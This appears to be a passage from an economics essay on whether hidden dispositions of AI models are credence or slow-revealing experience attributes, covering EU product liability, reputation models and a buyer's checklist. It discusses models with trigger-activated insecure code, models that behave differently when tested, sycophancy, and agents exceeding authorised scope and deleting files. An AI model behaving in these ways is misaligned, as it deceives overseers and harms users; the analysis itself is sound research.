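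The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly covers software, and one of its recitals treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance notes. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected in May 2026. A victim has three years to start proceedings from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if she couldn't start proceedings in time because a personal injury was slow to appear.

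These limits would exclude some of the people harmed in the older cases. A woman who developed cancer at 19 because of DES could claim under the 25-year limit, but a woman diagnosed at 42 could not. Many people with mesothelioma would also be too late. The longer limit probably wouldn't help someone hurt by a 17-year-old Takata inflator, because the text makes an exception for latent injuries but doesn't mention latent defects. The inflator's defect took years to appear, but the injury was instantaneous.

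A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence under certain conditions. Where it remains, it protects developers best against claims about the dispositions that are hardest to detect, which buyers are also least able to check. A developer can't use the defence just because it never looked for the defect, since the test is whether anyone could have discovered it. The test also applies while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which suggests that a company hosting a model has to keep up with new methods of finding faults.

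Victims also get help with evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product defective if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect, or a causal link, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut either presumption. These rules may matter more than the time limits to a victim who could never have examined the model herself. In the GM case, a lawsuit uncovered the changed switch after the company's investigation had missed it.

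But the directive does little for a business that buys a model. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work doesn't count, nor does data used for professional purposes. If an agent deletes a woman's family photographs, she may have a claim, but a company whose customer database is deleted has to rely on its contract or on other national law. A leak of passwords seems to fall outside these categories, though data protection law may cover it.

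### Where a model differs from an inflator

A model's weights don't rust or absorb moisture, so a copy from three years ago, run with the same software and settings, has the same dispositions it had on its first day. A tester can also run as many copies as she can afford, but can set off an inflator only once. A fault in a popular model reaches millions of people in the first week, while the Cobalts with the bad switch reached the roads over several years. Lags of decades are therefore very unlikely for a fault that users can recognise in a single answer.

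The conditions around a model do change as users connect it to new tools, time passes, and the provider alters its standing instructions. Humidity similarly made the inflators dangerous after they left the factory. Testers can imitate such changes much faster for a model than for a propellant, but they have to guess which ones matter. Orbital ATK insisted on finding the root cause before designing accelerated ageing tests, because a test based on the wrong cause can match a few known failures and still give misleading results about the rest.

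Copying a model also doesn't make harms to its users develop faster. If years of flattery gradually made someone worse at taking criticism, the harm would take years to develop however many users the model had. To detect it, researchers would have to follow heavy and light users for a long time, allow for other differences between them, and know which models they had been using. Many people couldn't say which version they talked to last month, whereas women who took DES often had a medical record of it.

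A developer may also withdraw a model before a slow defect appears. Withdrawal prevents new exposure, but it can also end the investigation, because users switch to other models and the developer has less reason to study a product it no longer sells. Tests of a preserved copy may be less reliable than tests of an old airbag inflator, because a model that can tell it is being tested can behave differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

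A model's output can remain in use long after the model is retired, much as asbestos stays in the walls of buildings built before the bans. Suppose an assistant wrote login pages for thousands of companies, and an attacker finds a way into one of them four years after the assistant was retired. The other companies could quickly find out whether they have the same flaw if their records showed which model and version wrote each piece of code. Without such records, they would have to inspect all their code, and some would probably decide that it wasn't worth the cost.

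## Decide between credence and slow experience

If years of use haven't revealed a flaw, a buyer can't tell from that alone whether the flaw is a credence attribute or an experience attribute that takes longer to show. The difference affects the developer's behaviour, because its incentive to avoid the flaw depends on how likely the flaw is to reduce sales, and how soon.

### Who thinks what

The sceptics treat hidden dispositions as credence attributes, so they expect the market to reward only the appearance of good behaviour. Zhang, Li and Bao take this view in their model of certified AI, where they assume that users who can't diagnose errors never learn from using the product. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) prove that the repair market they model has no equilibrium without fraud. A customer visits one of two shops, the shop tells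 her how many hours of work she needs and how long the queue is, and she decides whether to seek a second opinion. Like the driver with the new engine, she never learns whether she needed all that work.

They get this result partly by leaving reputation out. Their customers care about a shop's queue and not about whose shop it is. The proof therefore shows what happens where reputation plays no part, which is a different claim from saying that reputation fails. Their real-world evidence is more troubling for the optimists. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did. Surgeons have names to protect and careers that last decades, yet patients who couldn't judge the advice still seem to have had more surgery. (Doctors may also dislike operations for reasons of their own.)

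Most theoretical work on credence goods assumes that buyers have some protection. Dulleck and Kerschbamer noted in 2006 that every earlier model they surveyed assumed either that the customer could verify which treatment she got or that the seller was liable for an inadequate one. Someone who rents a closed AI model often has neither protection.

The optimists think hidden dispositions eventually become visible, and that a developer that stands to lose future business will therefore take care now. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) gives the economic version of this argument. A seller can profit by cutting quality until buyers notice, but it won't do so if good quality earns a high enough premium. Shapiro and the other economists on this side were writing about ordinary products, so we should work out how long buyers can take to notice before the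 argument fails.

### How delay weakens the incentive

Suppose a developer earns a profit of π a year from a sound model. It could save another s a year by skimping on something buyers can't see, such as tests for security holes in the code the model writes. After T years, buyers discover this and trace it to the developer with probability a, and the developer then loses all later profit. Otherwise it keeps skimping forever. At an interest rate of r, a dollar received in T years is worth e^(−rT) dollars today.

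The honest developer's profits are worth π/r today. The skimping developer's would be worth (π + s)/r if nobody ever found out, but with probability a it loses everything after year T. Its expected profits are therefore worth

(π + s) × (1 − a × e^(−rT)) / r

Honest quality pays if π/r is at least this much, which rearranges to

π ≥ s × (e^(rT)/a − 1)

The table gives the annual profit needed to deter the developer from skimping, as a multiple of what skimping would save it, at an interest rate of 10%.

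| Delay before discovery | Buyers certain to trace it (a = 1) | Even chance (a = 0.5) | One chance in ten (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.0008 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 year | 0.11 | 1.2 | 10 |
| 10 years | 1.7 | 4.4 | 26 |
| 30 years | 19 | 39 | 200 |

If buyers are certain to trace the flaw, a year's delay hardly weakens the incentive. Even the longest lag among the ten model faults would by itself require a profit of only about 0.07s. Poor attribution weakens the incentive much more. At this interest rate, halving the chance that buyers trace the flaw has the same effect as another seven years of delay, and cutting it from certainty to one in ten has the same effect as another 23 years.

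So the two positions differ in degree. As T grows without limit, or as a falls to zero, the required profit grows without limit, and in that limiting case the attribute is a credence attribute. In all other cases, reputation still gives the developer some reason to take care, though perhaps not enough. The sceptics' case is weak if it relies on delay, at least for faults like those in the table of lags, but much stronger if they argue that buyers will never connect the harm with the model. The recorded lags can't be used to rebut that argument, since they come only from faults that somebody did connect.

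### The older results

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied sellers who face no legal penalty for cheating and can only lose customers. They assumed that if a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next purchase. Even when word spreads that fast, a firm that sells at the competitive price will cheat, because it earns no profit by staying honest. To keep the firm honest, buyers have to pay enough above cost to give it a continuing profit. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

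In their model, a firm stays honest if one period of cheating would earn it less than (1 + r)/r times its honest profit per period, or 21 times at 5% interest. If the firm sells the same amount either way, the condition becomes π ≥ rs, which is nearly the same as the formula above when the delay is one period and discovery is certain.

Some of Klein and Leffler's simplifying assumptions are doubtful for language models. One is that buyers know which firm made the product. If they don't, a bad product hurts the whole industry's reputation, and the firm that made it bears only part of the harm. Buyers may not know whose model they are using if an application doesn't disclose it. Klein and Leffler also say the premium has to be higher if buyers forget, share information poorly, or are continually joined by new buyers who haven't heard about a firm's bad products.

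Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an earlier version of the 1983 article, calculates how the price premium for quality depends on how long buyers take to learn it. If they learn after one period, the premium is the interest rate r times the cost saving from making the product badly. At 10% interest, a product that costs 10 to make well and 6 to make badly would sell for 10.40. If buyers learn after n periods, the premium is (1 + r)ⁿ − 1 times the saving. For a ten-year delay at the same rate, the multiple is 1.6, close to the 1.7 in the table.

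Shapiro's result for imperfect detection is much more encouraging. If buyers have a 50% chance of detecting the true quality in each period, the premium is r/0.5, or 0.2 times the saving, compared with 1.2 times in the formula above. His premium is lower because his seller risks detection every period, whereas the developer in the formula risks it only once. Which assumption is more realistic depends on why buyers fail to trace a flaw. If investigators of a leaked database happen to miss the line of code responsible, they may find it after the next leak. But if nobody kept a record of which model wrote the code, the next investigation will probably fail for the same reason.

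Uncertainty about when a flaw will be discovered also lowers the required profit. Suppose an undiscovered flaw is equally likely to come to light on any day and buyers are certain to trace it. The required profit is then r × m × s, where m is the average delay. For an average delay of 30 years, that is 3s, compared with 19s for a fixed 30-year delay, because a developer that skimps might go undetected for 60 years but might also lose its customers within a year. The very large multiples for long delays therefore apply mainly to flaws that can't appear early, such as a cancer that takes decades to develop.

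Shapiro includes attributes that are hard to detect even after purchase, such as safety features. He handles them, along with long lags and infrequent purchases, by raising r in the same equation. This is good support for treating the dispute as one of degree. But even when reputation keeps sellers honest, higher premiums lead some buyers to settle for lower quality or stop buying.

A legal minimum standard can lower the premium by reducing what a seller could save by skimping on quality. If a good product costs 10 to produce and the worst legal one costs 2, skimping saves 8. If a stricter minimum raises the cost of the worst legal product to 6, skimping saves only 4, and the premium halves. But to enforce a minimum for hidden dispositions, an inspector would need to be able to tell when a model fell below it. A rule that requires certain tests is easier to enforce than one that requires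 a certain disposition.

### What the seller has to know

The most important assumption is that the seller knows what it is skimping on, as Shapiro's manufacturer does when it chooses a cheaper part. A developer often doesn't know whether its model has a particular flaw, but it can save the cost of testing for one.

Suppose the chance that the flaw exists is one in ten. A developer then expects to lose only a tenth as much by skipping the search, and *a* in the formula falls to a tenth of its value. With certain attribution and a delay of one year, the required profit rises from 0.11 times the cost of the search to 10 times. It's reasonable for the incentive to weaken somewhat, since searching for rare flaws does less good on average. But reputation can't make a developer search for a flaw that nobody there has thought of.

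It is also a strong assumption that the developer loses all later profit once buyers find out. If discovery drives away only a share f of the business, a × f replaces a. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year and could save $20 million by dropping a testing programme, and buyers are certain to find out eventually. If all of them would then leave, dropping the programme loses money as long as they find out within 39 years. If only 5% would leave, the limit is about nine years. If fewer than 2% would leave, dropping the programme is profitable even if buyers find out the same day.

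The interest rate also has to reflect how secure the business is. A developer that sees a one-in-three chance each year of losing its customers to a rival anyway should reason as if r were about 50%. With a = 1, a one-year delay then requires a profit of 0.65s, and a ten-year delay 147s. Fierce competition could make developers less careful about slow flaws, because they expect to lose their customers before the flaws are discovered. A manager who plans to leave in two years could be less careful for a similar reason.

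A developer also fixes most of a model's dispositions during training, before selling it. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, found that when sellers set quality once and for all, it is always lower than it would be if buyers could see it, even when buyers' expectations are correct. Developers do release new versions, which gives them a reason to protect their reputations. That reason is stronger if buyers hold the old version's faults against the new one.

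### When the version has already gone

Versions can be short-lived, but time on sale varies widely. The 7 October version of GPT-6 Luna lasted 22 days before an update replaced it, while GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about 21 months, from May 2024 until February 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that a model spends a median of about seven weeks at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. A model that loses first place usually stays on sale, so this figure measures how quickly attention moves on.

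A flaw that takes three years to discover would outlast all of these. The developer can then say, perhaps truthfully, that the fault was in an old model. The required profit would be 0.35s if buyers ignored this and all of them left, but 4.4s if only a quarter of the business left.

Buyers have good reason to dismiss the discovery if the cause was specific to the old version. For example, once engineers had fixed the bug that sent Claude requests to the wrong servers, it was little help in predicting how Anthropic's later models would behave. Buyers have less reason to dismiss the discovery if the cause was a training method the developer still uses. The tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins came from a reward during training and was still there several versions later.

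Concealment about one model also gives buyers reason to distrust later ones, because it is evidence about the company. When Volkswagen's cheating became public, customers could not reasonably treat it as a problem with only the 2009 model.

Anyone who still has the prompt that exposed the old flaw can settle some of these arguments by trying it on the current version. If the new model fails too, no one can claim that the update fixed the flaw. A pass is weaker evidence that the flaw is gone, since the developer may have trained the model on that prompt. A fix in the new model also doesn't help a company that still runs code the old model wrote.

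### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No customer had used the model, so none could have complained or cancelled a subscription over it.

The decision is good evidence against the simplest sceptical view, that developers act only on what customers have already seen. It is weaker evidence that reputation influences how developers handle hidden dispositions, because several other things could explain the decision.

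OpenAI may simply have expected customers to find out. An agent that exceeds its authority can delete files or break into someone's server, and GPT-5.6 Sol's file deletions became public within days. The delay before discovery is short for such conduct, and the harm is easy to attribute to the model, so the formula predicts caution even from a developer that cares only about profit.

OpenAI was probably also under pressure from governments and victims. After the Hugging Face, Medicare and wiki incidents, another could have led to lawsuits or new laws, whatever paying customers thought. OpenAI also runs these models on its own systems, where an agent that ignores its limits is a danger to the company. Its staff and investors may also have been worried, or its managers may have thought releasing the model would be wrong.

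OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 because customers had reacted well to it, despite its testers' doubts. In 2026, the company held back a model before customers had any opinion of it. OpenAI may have learned from the earlier mistake, but a company that responded only to outside pressure might have made the same two decisions, because flattery pleases the people who could complain about it, while an agent that exceeds its authority quickly angers people.

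A more informative case would be a developer that gave up a profitable release over a flaw that neither customers nor victims were ever likely to trace. Such cases may exist, but they would be hard to find because a developer that fixes a flaw before release has little reason to announce it. Releases that went ahead despite a similar flaw would be just as hard to find.

### Six questions

A buyer can put the checks in order. The first four questions let her classify the property, and the last two help her judge whether other customers will pressure the developer on her behalf.

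1. Can she check it before purchase for less than the loss the check should save her, or read a result from someone who has? If so, it is a search attribute.
2. Can ordinary use bring about the trigger at all? If not, it is a credence attribute.
3. When the failure happens, will anyone recognise it and trace it to the model? If almost nobody ever will, it is a credence attribute.
4. How long will that take, with everyone's experience pooled, compared with how long the version stays on sale? If it takes less time, it is an ordinary experience attribute, and if it takes much more, a slow-revealing one.
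5. Would customers who knew about the flaw pay to avoid it? If the harm falls on other people, many wouldn't.
6. Is the developer's profit large enough, compared with what it saves by neglecting the property, to make care worthwhile?

The table shows how this might work for the 50-person firm. The delays and probabilities are guesses about the market as a whole, and the interest rate is 10%. The variable *a* is the chance of attribution multiplied by the share of business the developer would lose.

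| Property | Delay | a | Profit needed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 1 month | 0.9 | 0.12s | Experience |
| Flattery that has been there since release | 5 years | 0.2 | 7.2s | Slow-revealing experience |
| Insecure code, natural trigger | 3 years | 0.1 | 12.5s | Slow-revealing experience for the market, often credence for the firm |
| Insecure code, arbitrary string | No limit | Near 0 | No profit is enough | Credence |
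| Misconduct that needs more capability | Unknown | Near 0 | No profit is enough | Credence, unless the model slips early |

**Fabricated citations.** The firm probably won't test for these, but its staff or clients will come across some, and anyone who repeats the search will get the same result. The 0.9 may be too high, because customers who find that every model invents some sources have no better model to switch to. If a were 0.3, the developer would need a profit of 2.4s.

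**Flattery.** Developers have a strong incentive to avoid a sudden increase in flattery like GPT-4o's, but probably a weaker one to avoid mild flattery that was there from the start. When a plan the model praised fails two years later, the firm's director will probably blame the market. Other users or researchers should eventually discover the flattery, but that may not hurt the developer much. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the flattering model, and the fifth question has an awkward answer if customers would pay to keep the flattery.

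**Insecure code after a trigger.** If the trigger is a common topic, the third question is the difficult one, because few people investigating an attack will ask which model wrote the code or what else was in the prompt. Even at a multiple of 12.5, the developer with a profit of $1 billion and a $20 million testing programme should still pay for the tests, because its ratio is 50, provided somebody there thinks of the right topics to try. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, the firm can stop at the second question, and its only protection is a check by someone with access to the model's weights or training data.

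**Conduct at higher capability.** The firm stops at the second question here too because, by the equal-likelihood argument, a clean record is no evidence against misbehavior that would appear only with abilities or opportunities the model doesn't yet have. If such models tend to attempt misbehavior too early and fail, the property moves up the table to slow-revealing experience, and the guess for *a* should rise with each failed attempt that becomes public.

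Reputation also has a limited effect in this case, however reliably misconduct is traced to the developer, because customers can take away at most its future profit. If the misconduct would do $100 billion of damage and the developer's future is worth $10 billion, even certain and immediate punishment gives it only a tenth of the incentive it should have. Unless the law also requires the developer to carry insurance, liability has the same limit, because a bankrupt company can't pay further damages.
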